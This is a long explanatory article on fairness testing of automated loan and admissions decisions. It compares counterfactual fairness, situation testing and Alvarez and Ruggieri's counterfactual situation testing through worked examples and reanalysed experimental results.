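| Carol | 69% | Almost 100% | 31 |

The penalty now puts all three women at a visible disadvantage. It also changes how much each woman's result depends on luck. Carol has a 31% chance of being denied a loan that her counterfactual would almost certainly get. Ana's result depends less on luck than her counterfactual's, but only because the bank is almost certain to reject her. An auditor who measured only the stability of each decision would find nothing wrong with Ana's.

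### Disagreement between similarly accurate models

The random amounts in that example are invented, but researchers can measure a similar instability by training many models on the same task. Models with about the same overall accuracy may still make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The decision about that person then depends on which model an institution happened to choose.

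Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined this in Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, each with 43 features. Their test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

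They tested for multiplicity in simple scoring systems they built themselves, not in RisCanvi itself. These systems give each feature a whole number of points and predict reoffending if the total reaches a threshold. They started from ten accurate models, then searched for others whose error on the training data was at most 0.01 higher and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This gave them 78 models.

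All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test set. Two models picked at random would agree about a randomly picked person 91% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated among people whose distance from the threshold, averaged over the 78 models, was small. Predictions for people far from the threshold were almost perfectly consistent. The points that the models gave to individual features varied considerably, so the models were not near-copies of one another.

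This is much more agreement than accuracy alone would guarantee. Singh and Castillo prove that the average agreement between pairs of models in a set of K models is at least

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and δ is the fractional part of μ. The reasoning is that if r models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of the starting models on the test set, agreement could be as low as 54%. The actual figure was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

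The study covers one prison system and one family of simple models. Singh and Castillo note that earlier work often found more disagreement between models on other datasets. They suggest that their extra requirements, such as similar error rates across groups, may have excluded models that would have disagreed more. They did not establish whether an acceptable model outside their set of 78 would change a particular person's prediction. Adding models could reduce the share of people on whom all the models agree, but could not increase it.

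Arbitrariness may also affect some groups more than others. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research that found that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. One possible reason, illustrated by the loan model, is that a penalty can move people like Carol, who would otherwise have been comfortably accepted, close to the threshold.

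### Distance from the threshold and nearby data

A person's margin does not fully determine how easily a prediction can change. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* for counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an input that change a model's prediction. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with another 3,100 in her account. Unlike the causal counterfactuals in the rest of the loan example, these explanations don't require working out how the applicant's record would have differed if she had belonged to another group.

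The researchers used images, text and combinations of the two. They kept each model's internal representation of the data fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on top of it. They then searched within a limited distance of each example for a point where the prediction changed, and related the results to two quantities. One was the distance to the decision boundary:

distance ≈ |g| / ‖∇g‖

Here g is the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely answers, and ‖∇g‖ is how steeply that gap changes as the example moves. The other quantity was the distance to the nearest real examples of the alternative answer, which indicates whether the new point would resemble anything in the data.

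Predictions were easiest to change when the boundary was close and there were real examples of the alternative answer nearby. Together, these two quantities predicted the results better than distance to the boundary alone. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how easily a model's predictions could be changed. On a dataset of handwritten digits, two models whose accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point differed by 65 percentage points in how often the search changed the prediction. On film reviews, Gemou and colleagues retrained only the final classifier from different random starting points. Accuracy barely changed, but the share of predictions that the search could change varied by up to 33 percentage points.

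The study does not directly address gender or other protected attributes, and its results may not carry over to loan records or to more complex classifiers. But it supports the narrower point that two models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different boundaries around the same people. An auditor who knows only that a bank's new model is as accurate as its old one cannot tell whether Carol would keep her loan.

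### Why reducing arbitrariness may not remove the penalty

Some disagreement between models is avoidable. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested a procedure called Reconcile. It takes two models and finds a group of people for whom one consistently gives higher probabilities than the other. At least one model must be wrong about that group on average, so the procedure compares both with the group's outcomes and corrects the one that is further off. It repeats this until little disagreement remains.

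Behzad and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models with similar accuracy, using five datasets that are common in fairness research. It never needed more than seven rounds, and in nearly all cases no disagreement remained. However, they counted two predictions as disagreeing only if the probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points. Two reconciled models could give the same person a 45% and a 55% chance of repaying a loan, and with a threshold of 50%, that person would get the loan under only one of them.

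Agreement between models is also not evidence that they treat people fairly. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, stress that models can agree on a prediction and all be wrong. Models can also all penalize the same person. Any model that relies on salary and balance in roughly the way the bank's does would give Ana a much lower score than her counterfactual. If women's lower salaries do predict more missed payments, reconciling two such models would not change this.

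Remedies for arbitrariness can turn a penalty hidden by the threshold into unequal decisions. Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, so that the institution rather than the individual bears the consequences of uncertainty. On the test set, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from an average of 43.0% for the starting models to 27.8%. The share of reoffenders whom the models missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%.

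A bank could adopt the same principle by accepting anyone whom at least one of its models would accept. Suppose it has three models, whose weights for balance are 4.8, 5 and 5.1. The policy would protect Carol, whom only the first model would reject. It would also give a loan to Ana's counterfactual, whom the third model would accept, but not to Ana, whom all three would reject. Ana and her counterfactual passed the fairness check under the original rule but would fail it under this policy.

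Human review of uncertain cases has a similar limitation. Banerjee and colleagues propose a score for deciding which predictions to send to an expert, based on the average margin across several models and on how much predictions vary when the input changes slightly. In their experiments, using several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that escaped review and moderately increased the number of reviews. But if the bank reviewed every applicant within 10,000 points of the threshold, a loan officer would look again at Carol and at Ana's counterfactual but not at Ana, because the penalty has put her 45,000 points below the threshold.

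## How counterfactual situation testing works

Ana and Carol both pass the counterfactual fairness check, but a comparison with other applicants would reveal their disadvantage. The bank rejects some women with records like Carol's and almost no men with records like her counterfactual's. Counterfactual situation testing (CST), which Alvarez and Ruggieri developed, measures this difference in rejection rates. It adapts situation testing, an older method that investigators use to gather evidence of discrimination for court cases.

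### From testers to nearest neighbours

In traditional situation testing, an investigator sends matched testers to the same employer, landlord or bank. The testers have similar qualifications but differ in a protected attribute such as gender. If a landlord repeatedly offers viewings to the men and turns away the women, the investigator has evidence that gender was the reason.

An auditor who has only a bank's past decisions can look for matches in the data instead. Thanh, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, did this with k-nearest neighbours, a standard method for finding the k records most similar to a given one. To test a woman's case, the auditor finds the k women and the k men whose records are closest to hers, then compares how the bank treated the two groups. If the difference is significant, the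 auditor labels her as a possible victim of discrimination. The paper proposes training a model on these labels to find patterns in who suffers discrimination, or changing the decisions for labelled people before using the data to train a new classifier.

Zhang, Wu and Wu brought causal inference into situation testing in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016), but they still compared people from different groups who had similar characteristics.

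Situation testing would miss most of the penalty in the loan model because a man with Carol's record gets the same score as she does. The bank would probably reject the men and women with records most similar to hers at about the same rate, and any difference would come from which records happened to be in the dataset.

### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the assumption behind such matches that a person's race could change while everything else about them stayed the same. She notes that most academics see racial categories as products of history, not biology. On that view, race has already shaped a person's schooling, neighbourhood and health care by the time a decision-maker meets them. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see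 how New York treats a white man. She argues that it is meaningless to talk about a white Eddie Murphy, because living as a black man in the United States formed every aspect of who he is.

Her examples come from policing, but she says the analysis also applies to credit and, with modifications, to sex. Alvarez and Ruggieri apply it to lending. An auditor who compares Carol with men who earn 100,000 treats her salary as a neutral fact, although being a woman has lowered it by 15,000.

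The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin defend a narrower version of the approach that Kohler-Hausmann criticises. They study how a decision-maker reacts on perceiving someone's race, and take everything that happened earlier as given. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this excludes, by definition, the ways race had already made people different. The dispute is partly about whether decision-makers are responsible for differences they did not create, such as a pay gap between a bank's applicants.

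Kohler-Hausmann argues that statistical technique cannot settle which differences between people an investigator should adjust for. She discusses a 2015 case in which a judge rejected an analysis of 20,059 traffic stops in North Carolina. The judge objected that the Latino and non-Latino drivers being compared were not similar enough, because the analysis left out factors such as their attitude towards the police. In her view, choosing which factors to include means deciding what police may fairly take into account.

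Her conclusion is more radical than CST. She would define discrimination as acting on or reproducing a social category in a morally objectionable way, rather than through counterfactuals. This is an alternative definition, although Alvarez and Ruggieri complained in 2024 that she offers no alternative to the current model. She does not offer a test that an auditor could run.

CST addresses the part of her objection about salary. When the auditor changes an applicant's gender, the applicant's salary and balance change too. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase she used in a 2021 panel discussion but not in her article. CST still assumes that it makes sense to ask what Carol's record would have been if she had been a man, and the loan model adjusts only two facts about her life.

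### What the test requires

The auditor needs data, a causal model and several settings. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the legal context to determine most of these settings. They chose the values below for their main experiments.

| Input | Purpose | Value in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Supply the real applicants for both groups | Simulated loan applications and law school records |
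| Classifier | Gives the counterfactual's decision | A fixed formula for each dataset |
| Causal model | Produces each complainant's counterfactual | One agreed model for each dataset |
| k | Sets the size of each group | 15, 30, 50, 100 or 250 |
| Distance, d | Measures how similar two records are | Average difference across features |
| Accepted deviation, τ | Sets how large a gap in rejection rates is tolerable | 0 |
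| Significance level, α | Sets how strong the statistical evidence must be | 0.05 |

The auditor needs the classifier only if the comparison includes the counterfactual's own decision. Otherwise, recorded decisions are enough.

### Building the two groups

The test treats every woman in the dataset in turn as the complainant, whether or not she got a loan. For each one, the auditor follows these steps:

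1. Separate the dataset into women and men.
2. Use the causal model to compute the complainant's counterfactual.
3. Find the k women whose records are closest to the complainant's. They form the control group.
4. Find the k men whose records are closest to her counterfactual's. They form the test group.
5. Calculate the share of each group that the bank rejected, and subtract the men's share from the women's.

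Step 4 is the main difference from ordinary situation testing, which uses men close to the complainant's own record rather than the counterfactual one. Both groups consist of real applicants, and the auditor uses the counterfactual only to choose the men.

In counterfactual situation testing, the control group consists of members of the protected group, in this case women. The term can be misleading because in a drug trial it usually means the people who do not get the drug. Alvarez and Ruggieri compare the complainant with these women without adjusting their records, because they assume that all of them have experienced being a woman in the same way.

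The distance between two records is the average of the distances between their features:

d(x, x′) = [d₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + dₘ(xₘ, x′ₘ)] / m

Here m is the number of features. For a numerical feature, the auditor divides the difference between the two values by the range of that feature in the data:

dᵢ = |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / (max − min)

For a categorical feature, such as type of job, dᵢ is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ. Statisticians call the combined measure Gower's distance. It excludes the protected attribute and the bank's decision.

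Suppose that salaries in the loan data span 200,000 and balances span 80,000. Two other women are equally close to Carol, who earns 100,000 and has a balance of 26,000:

- One earns 104,000 and has the same balance. Her distance from Carol is (4,000/200,000 + 0)/2 = 0.01, and her score is 234,000.
- The other earns the same as Carol and has a balance of 24,400. Her distance is (0 + 1,600/80,000)/2 = 0.01, and her score is 222,000.

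The bank accepts the woman with the higher salary and rejects the woman with the lower balance. Both may belong to Carol's control group, so the group can contain rejected women even though Carol got her loan.

Alvarez and Ruggieri used this distance because the 2011 method did, which made the two methods easier to compare. An auditor could choose a different measure, or set a maximum distance so that people with very different records are not included just to fill a group.

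### The rejection gap and its confidence interval

If p_c is the rejection rate in the control group and p_t is the rate in the test group, the rejection gap is

Δp = p_c − p_t

Δp ranges from −1, when the bank rejected all the men and none of the women, to 1, when it rejected all the women and none of the men. CST reports potential individual discrimination if Δp exceeds τ. With τ = 0, it does so whenever the bank rejected a larger share of the women than of the men. A court willing to tolerate a difference of 5 percentage points could set τ to 0.05.

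A small gap could be due to chance in which people happened to be nearby. An auditor cannot find a pattern by rerunning the decision many times, because a woman cannot keep applying to the bank as a slightly different applicant, and a deterministic classifier would always give the same answer to the same record. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore use her neighbours in place of repeated applications.

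They assume that there is a true gap, π, of which Δp is an estimate, and test the hypothesis that π equals τ against the alternative that it is larger. The test uses a one-sided confidence interval, which has a lower limit but no upper limit:

lower limit = Δp − z · √( [p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k )

The value of z depends on α and is about 1.645 when α is 0.05. The square root estimates how much Δp would vary by chance, and it shrinks as the groups get larger. If the lower limit is above τ, the result is statistically significant. The formula in the 2023 version of the paper has a minus sign where the plus sign should be. Alvarez and Ruggieri later corrected it and explained that their code had always used the plus sign. The formula relies on an approximation that can be poor for small groups, so a positive result from small groups may be less reliable.

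In CST, a case counts as detected if the gap Δp is above τ, and as statistically significant if the lower limit is also above τ. An auditor can look for favourable treatment instead by setting τ below zero and checking whether Δp falls below it.

Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a significant result as prima facie evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to support a presumption of discrimination unless the other side rebuts it. Under European Union law, the burden of proof then shifts to the defendant. A bank accused of indirect discrimination could still argue that it has a legitimate reason to use salary and balance, and that its use of them is proportionate.

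### Including the complainant and her counterfactual

The two searches centre on the complainant and her counterfactual, and the auditor can include or exclude the decisions these two received. Excluding them makes the results comparable with ordinary situation testing, which leaves out the complainant. If the auditor includes them, the results can be compared with counterfactual fairness, which uses only those two decisions. Each group then has k + 1 members, so k + 1 replaces k in the rejection rates and the interval.

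The complainant is always her own nearest neighbour, so an auditor who wants to exclude her must remove her from the search results. Alvarez and Ruggieri's 2023 routine looks up k + 1 neighbours so that k remain if she is removed.

Complainant 147 in the loan experiment shows how the version that includes the centres works. With k = 15, each group had 16 members. The bank rejected half of the control group and none of the test group:

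- p_c = 8/16 = 0.50
- p_t = 0/16 = 0.00
- Δp = 0.50
- lower limit = 0.50 − 1.645 · √(0.25/16) ≈ 0.29

The lower limit is well above zero, so the result is significant. The test group included her male counterfactual, so the bank would have accepted him. Alvarez and Ruggieri list her among the people who pass the counterfactual fairness check, so the bank must have accepted her too. The eight rejected women were therefore all among her 15 neighbours. She is in much the same position as Carol, who got her loan although the bank rejects many women like her.

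Including complainant 147 made the gap slightly smaller because it added an accepted woman to the control group. Without the two centres, p_c would be 8/15, or 0.53, and the lower limit would be 0.32.

Complainant 5 also passed the counterfactual fairness check, but the evidence in her case is much weaker. The bank rejected one member of her control group and nobody in her test group. Her gap of 0.06 counts as a detected case because it is above zero, but it is not significant because its lower limit is −0.04. With 16 people in each group and no rejected men, the bank would have to reject three women for the gap to be significant.

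Alvarez and Ruggieri use a two-sided interval to express uncertainty about the counterfactual fairness check itself, because a difference in either direction would matter. For complainant 147, the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.75.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Alvarez and Ruggieri state as a proposition that "Counterfactual fairness does not imply nor it is implied by individual discrimination", where individual discrimination means a rejection gap above τ. Their proof sketch establishes the more useful claim that counterfactual fairness neither implies nor is implied by the absence of such discrimination. A person can pass the counterfactual fairness check despite a gap above τ, or fail it without one.

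To show that someone can pass the check and still have a gap, the proof considers a woman and a counterfactual whom the bank both rejects. Suppose that the bank also rejects all of her k nearest neighbours, so p_c = 1. Her counterfactual is closer to the threshold, so some of the men around him are above it. If the bank rejects less than a share 1 − τ of those men, then

Δp = 1 − p_t > 1 − (1 − τ) = τ

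and CST detects a case.

Ana fits this description. The bank rejects all the women near her, but her counterfactual is only 1,500 points below the threshold. Suppose the bank rejects 9 of the 15 men nearest to her counterfactual and accepts the other 6. Without the centres (Ana and her counterfactual), Δp is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the lower limit is 0.19. The bank rejects both of them, so including them makes Δp 1 − 10/16 = 0.375 and the lower limit 0.18, and the result is significant either way.

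The same reasoning works in reverse for Carol and complainant 147, whose gaps come from rejections among the women around them.

A person can fail the check without having a gap above τ. The proof uses the case of a woman whom the bank rejects and whose counterfactual it accepts. She fails the check, but the rejection rates among her neighbours and his may still be almost equal. Complainant 150 in the loan experiment is an example. With k = 15 and the centres included, the rejection rate was 1.00 (16 out of 16) in her group and 0.94 (15 out of 16) in her counterfactual's. The only accepted person in either group was her counterfactual, so without the centres both rates are 1.00 and the gap is zero.

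When CST includes the centres, its ability to detect such a case depends on k and τ. The counterfactual's acceptance adds 1/(k + 1) to the gap. With k = 15 that is about 0.06, enough to exceed a τ of 0.05, but with k = 30 it is about 0.03.

Whether an auditor should dismiss complainant 150's case is debatable. The real men nearest to her male counterfactual did no better than the women near her, so the counterfactual's acceptance may be unrepresentative. But Alvarez and Ruggieri warn against judging a counterfactual world by its resemblance to the real one. If society has held women back, some women's counterfactuals may have no close match among real men.

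As worded, the proposition also requires two ordinary combinations, in which the tests agree. Beth is an example of one, and a woman far above the threshold is an example of the other.

| | Rejection gap above τ | No rejection gap above τ |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as her counterfactual | Ana, Carol, complainant 147 | A woman who scores 350,000 |
| Different decision from her counterfactual | Beth | Complainant 150, with centres excluded |

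The proof deals with one complainant at a time and does not show that a rule that is counterfactually fair to everyone would put any of them at a disadvantage. CST could still report a gap under such a rule. Suppose the bank scores applicants only on their background factors, so that a woman and her counterfactual have the same score, perhaps 5,000 points above the threshold. If fewer women than men apply, the auditor must search more widely to find 15 women. Their scores might extend 7,000 points either side of hers, while those of the 15 men nearest her counterfactual extend only 4,000 points either side of his. Some of the women would then fall below the threshold but none of the men, even though the rule no longer penalises anyone for being a woman.

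### From no neighbours to the whole dataset

The choice of k determines whether CST behaves more like a test of one person's treatment or a comparison of two groups.

With k = 0 and the centres included, each group has one member. The gap is 1 if the bank rejects the complainant and accepts her counterfactual, 0 if both get the same decision, and −1 if the bank accepts her and rejects her counterfactual. With τ = 0, CST then detects exactly the women who fail the counterfactual fairness check because they do worse than their counterfactuals. It does not report women who fail because they do better.

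As k grows, the groups include people with a wider range of scores. The table below shows the effect on the three women in the loan model, assuming for simplicity that the neighbours' scores are spread evenly on either side of each centre.

| Neighbours' scores lie within | Ana's gap | Beth's gap | Carol's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3,000 points | 25% | 100% | 0% |
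| 10,000 points | 42.5% | 100% | 25% |
| 50,000 points | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |

With the narrowest groups, CST gives the same result as the counterfactual fairness check and detects only Beth's case. Ana's gap appears once the men near her counterfactual include some above the threshold, and Carol's appears once the women near her include some below it. With the widest groups, all three women have a gap of 43.5%, because each has the same penalty of 43,500 points over a range of 100,000.

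At the other extreme, every woman is in the control group and every man is in the test group, so the gap is the difference between the two groups' overall rejection rates. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) report that the bank in the loan experiment rejected 60.9% of women and 39.2% of men, a difference of 21.7 percentage points. Every woman would have this same gap, even one whose salary was so high that the bank would never reject her. Situation testing and CST would give identical answers, because the causal model moves the centre of the search, which makes no difference once the search includes everyone.

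The 2025 paper gives an acceptance probability of 13.5% for women and 40% for men. These figures seem to be accepted women and accepted men as shares of all applicants, since they add up to the overall acceptance rate of 53.5%. When converted to rates within each group, they are close to the 2023 figures.

An auditor therefore needs groups large enough to reveal a pattern but small enough that their members resemble the complainant and her counterfactual. Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that a court could set k, or that an auditor could use a power analysis, which calculates how many people a test needs to detect a gap of a given size. They note that traditional situation testing commonly uses 30 comparisons. But the records of 30 people may all be very close to the complainant's in a large dataset and very different from hers in a small one.

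## What the loan and law school experiments found

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested CST on decisions about simulated loan applicants and real law school applicants. In both datasets, CST flagged people who had passed the counterfactual fairness check. With k = 15, it flagged 44 such women in the loan data, 31 of them with statistically significant gaps. The published figures imply that the bank had accepted all 44, so they were in Carol's position rather than Ana's.

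### The loan experiment

The simulation produced 5,000 applicants from the original loan model, which has random penalties but the same decision rule as the simplified one. Each applicant was supposed to have a 45% chance of being a woman, but the dataset contains only 1,712 women, or 34%, which is too few to be due to chance.

The bank accepted 39.1% of the women and 60.8% of the men. Alvarez and Ruggieri reported in 2023 that it would have accepted 61.3% of the women if they had been men, so the penalties account for essentially all of the difference between the groups.

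In this experiment, a woman fails the check if the bank rejects her but would accept her counterfactual. That was true of 376 women, or 22%. No woman did better than her counterfactual, so the other 1,336 passed. CST, with the complainant and her counterfactual included in the groups, flagged all 376 and some of the women who passed:

| Neighbours in each group (k) | 15 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
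| Women who fail the check | 376 | 376 | 376 | 376 | 376 |
| Women CST flags | 420 | 434 | 453 | 480 | 557 |
| Women who pass but CST flags | 44 | 58 | 77 | 104 | 181 |
| Of these, women with significant gaps | 31 | 54 | 69 | 97 | 168 |

The last two rows come from subtraction. At k = 15, for example, 272 of the 420 flagged women had significant gaps. Of those 272, 241 had failed the check, which leaves 31 who had passed.

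The number of women who pass but are flagged quadruples between k = 15 and k = 250. At k = 250, each control group contains about 15% of all the women in the data, and many may have records quite different from the complainant's. The results for small groups are therefore better evidence of how the bank treats people who closely resemble her.

Whether CST flags more women than the check also depends on τ, the tolerated gap, which is zero in the table. With τ = 0.05, CST flags 420 women at k = 15, more than the 376 who fail the check. It flags fewer than 376 at larger values of k (309 at k = 30, 334 at k = 50 and 363 at k = 100), because one accepted counterfactual is no longer enough to exceed the tolerance.

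### Who the 44 women are

Alvarez and Ruggieri report averages for the women's groups but do not list the decisions for all 44 women. The bank's score is a weighted sum of salary and balance, so each group's average score can be calculated from its average salary and average balance.

| Average for the 44 women | Control groups | Test groups |
|---|---|---|
| People rejected, out of 16 | 5.23 | 0.00 |
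| Salary | 92,892 | 104,541 |
| Balance | 26,891 | 31,161 |
| Score | 227,345 | 260,348 |

A single rejection in any of the 44 test groups would have raised the average to 0.02, so there were no rejections. Because each test group included the woman's counterfactual, the bank would have accepted every counterfactual. All 44 women passed the check, so the bank must have accepted them too. This is an inference from the averages, since Alvarez and Ruggieri say only that the bank would accept someone with the average record of either group.

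They describe such cases as ones in which the complainant and her counterfactual are both close to the threshold. In these 44 cases, only the women seem to be close to it. The average score is about 2,300 points above the threshold in their control groups, where the bank rejected a third of the people, and about 35,000 points above it in the test groups.

The paper gives individual results for five of the women, including complainants 147 and 5. Complainant 2926 is the most extreme case. She got her loan, but the bank rejected 12 of the 15 women most similar to her. Her gap is 0.75, with a lower limit of 0.57. The bank rejected six of the 15 women most similar to complainant 435, whose gap of 0.38 is significant. For complainant 1958, it rejected only two of the similar women, and her gap of 0.13 is not significant.

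None of the 44 cases is like the example in Alvarez and Ruggieri's proof, where the bank rejects both the woman and her counterfactual. About 670 women in the data were in that position, and CST flagged none of them at k = 15. The paper does not give the same averages for larger groups, so some of the additional women flagged at k = 250 may be cases like Ana's.

### Test groups that fell short of the counterfactuals

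Cases like Ana's may have been absent because the men in the test groups had lower salaries and balances than the counterfactuals they were meant to resemble. This discrepancy appears in the results for the 272 women with significant gaps. Alvarez and Ruggieri report the average records in these women's groups both with and without the complainants and counterfactuals. Multiplying the average that includes them by 16 and subtracting 15 times the average that excludes them gives the average record of the complainants or counterfactuals themselves.

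| Average for the 272 women | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complainants | 87,603 | 24,953 | 212,366 |
| Their counterfactuals | 103,399 | 30,857 | 257,684 |
| The 15 men chosen for each test group | 98,392 | 28,888 | 242,833 |

The counterfactuals earn 15,796 more than the complainants, exactly the difference in the paper's worked example, which suggests this reconstruction is right. But the men in the test groups score almost 15,000 points lower than the counterfactuals. With nearly 3,300 men to choose from, the closest matches should be closer than that on average. Men's salaries in the simulation come in steps of 10,000, so some mismatch is inevitable, but it should raise the neighbours' salaries about as often as it lowers them. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

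It probably makes CST miss cases. If a counterfactual falls just short of the threshold, as Ana's does, and the men chosen to represent him score even lower, the bank will have rejected them too, so no gap appears.

The same problem could explain why many women failed the check without showing a gap. With the complainants and counterfactuals excluded, CST flagged 288 women at k = 15, and comparing this with the earlier totals gives the following breakdown:

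| | Gap among the neighbours | No gap among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 44 | 1,292 |
| Fails the check | 244 | 132 |

The two tests therefore give different results for 176 women, of whom 132 fail the check although their neighbours show no gap. Complainant 150, whose counterfactual was the only accepted person in either group, is typical of these 132. A search that found men closer to the counterfactuals would probably have flagged many of them, and perhaps some women whom the bank rejected along with their counterfactuals.

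The mismatch does not weaken the evidence about the 44 women who passed, because the bank accepted every man in their test groups even though those men probably scored lower than the counterfactuals.

### Comparison with situation testing

Ordinary situation testing found far fewer cases than CST. At k = 15 it flagged 55 women, 44 of them with significant gaps, while CST without the centres flagged the same 55 and 233 more. At k = 250 CST without the centres flagged 534 women and ordinary situation testing flagged 204. The difference between the methods therefore grew from 233 women to 330, although the ratio fell from about 5.2 to 2.6.

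The two methods use the same control groups, so the extra cases come entirely from which men each method uses for comparison. For the 233 women whom only CST flagged, the bank rejected 92% of the women in the control groups. Situation testing did not flag these 233 women because the bank also rejected 99% of the men with similar records. The bank rejected only 5% of the men whom CST used instead.

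Even the 55 cases may be weak evidence of gender discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri also searched for women whom the bank treated better than similar men. At k = 15, situation testing found 45, of whom 41 had significant gaps. At k = 100, it found more favoured women (118) than disadvantaged ones (107). The bank does not use gender in its decisions, so this rough balance suggests that many results in both directions came from small differences in who happened to be nearby. In the 55 cases, for example, the men whom situation testing selected earned about 1,800 more on average than the women.

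CST found no favoured women at any group size, and neither did the counterfactual fairness check. This is as expected, because being a woman can only lower an applicant's salary and balance in the simulation.

### The law school experiment

For a test on real records, Alvarez and Ruggieri used the American law school data that Kusner and colleagues had studied. It covers 21,790 applicants, of whom 43.8% are women and 16.1% are not white. The causal model also follows Kusner and colleagues, with race and gender both influencing university grades and scores on the law school admission test. The admissions rule is an invention. It accepts an applicant if

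0.6 × grade average + 0.4 × test score > 20.8

The cut-off comes from the median grades (3.93 out of 4) and test scores (46.1 out of 48) of students admitted to Yale. Although grades have the larger weight, the test matters far more because its scale is 12 times as long. Two extra points on the test make up for a grade average more than a full point lower.

The rule accepts only 505 people, or 2.3%. Alvarez and Ruggieri reported acceptance rates of 2.58% for white applicants and 0.94% for non-white applicants in 2023, and 2.65% for men and 1.88% for women. The results for k = 15, with the centres included, were as follows:

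| Protected group | Fail the check | Flagged by CST | Pass but flagged | Of these, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white applicants | 231 | 286 | At least 55 | 54 |
| Women | 56 | 99 | At least 43 | 34 |
| Non-white women | 113 | 130 | 17 | 17 |

Two of the figures are minimums because CST may not have flagged everyone who failed the check. With k = 250, CST flagged 503 non-white applicants, 493 women and 199 non-white women. When Alvarez and Ruggieri raised τ to 0.05 in the separate tests for race and gender, CST still flagged more people than failed the check.

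Unlike the loan data, the law school data must include cases like Ana's. At an acceptance rate of 0.94%, the rule accepted only about 33 non-white applicants. But 54 non-white applicants passed the check and had significant gaps, so the rule must have rejected at least 21 of them. Since they passed the check, the rule would have rejected their counterfactuals too. The pattern in the proof therefore occurs in real records, given the assumed causal model.

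However, that model may exaggerate the effect of race. The 231 people who fail the check are non-white applicants whom the rule rejected but would have accepted had they been white. They alone make up 6.6% of non-white applicants, more than twice the acceptance rate of actual white applicants. If the model were accurate and background factors were distributed equally across the two groups, non-white applicants treated as white would be accepted at about the same rate as actual white applicants, as they are in the loan data. Either the non-white applicants had unusually favourable background factors, or the model raises their grades and test scores too much when it changes their race. If it raises them too much, both the check and CST would flag too many people.

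The gender results do not have this problem. Adding the 56 women who failed the check to those the rule accepted gives women an acceptance rate of about 2.5%, close to the men's 2.65%. But for gender, CST found little that situation testing did not. Without the centres, at k = 15, CST flagged 78 women and situation testing flagged 77, and fewer of CST's cases were significant (43 against 57). For race, CST flagged 256 cases and situation testing flagged 33. Using counterfactuals makes a large difference only when the protected attribute has a large effect on the records in the causal model.

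### Race and gender combined

The figures for non-white women come from treating the combination of race and gender as a single protected attribute. Lawyers call disadvantage tied to such a combination intersectional discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri estimated a new causal model for this attribute and compared non-white women with everyone else, including white women and non-white men.

Another analysis used separate tests for race and gender and counted only the non-white women flagged by both, which corresponds to what lawyers call multiple discrimination. At k = 15, it flagged nine women, compared with 130 under the combined test. Four of the nine had significant gaps.

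The separate gender test caused most of the difference. Among the women whom only the combined test flagged, the gender test compared groups with average rejection rates of 96% and 94%, a gap too small to detect in most cases. The race test compared average rates of 93% and 23%. A woman could therefore have strong evidence of racial disadvantage and still fail to qualify because the gender test did not detect a gap.

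Alvarez and Ruggieri expected the opposite result, since fewer people usually meet two conditions than one. They think their finding supports a concern among legal scholars that European Union law, which recognises only multiple discrimination, can overlook people at the intersection of two groups.

### What happens when a model is fair to everyone

Neither experiment's classifier was counterfactually fair as a whole. The bank's rule failed the counterfactual fairness check for 22% of women, and the admissions rule failed it for 6.6% of non-white applicants and 0.6% of women. The 2025 paper's abstract describes CST as finding more cases "even when the model is counterfactually fair", but the experiments support this only for individuals who pass the check under a rule that fails it for others. Both rules were also fixed formulas the researchers chose, so the results do not show how often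 the problem arises in models trained on data.

This limits what we can conclude from the 44 loan cases. The penalty that makes Beth fail the check also puts Carol much closer to the threshold than her counterfactual. If the bank scored people only on their background factors, many of the 44 gaps would probably shrink or disappear. Some might remain under a counterfactually fair rule, because of unequal margins or unequally spread groups.

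No published experiment appears to apply CST to a model trained to be counterfactually fair. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* comes closest. The researchers trained image classifiers with two methods designed for counterfactual fairness and two designed for individual fairness, using an AI image editor to produce a counterfactual version of each picture. They considered only models that kept at least 98% of an ordinary classifier's accuracy. They measured how much predictions differed between pictures and their counterfactuals, and how much error rates differed between groups. They did not make the comparison CST would require, between the decisions for pictures similar to the original and those for pictures similar to its counterfactual.

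## When a positive result can be trusted

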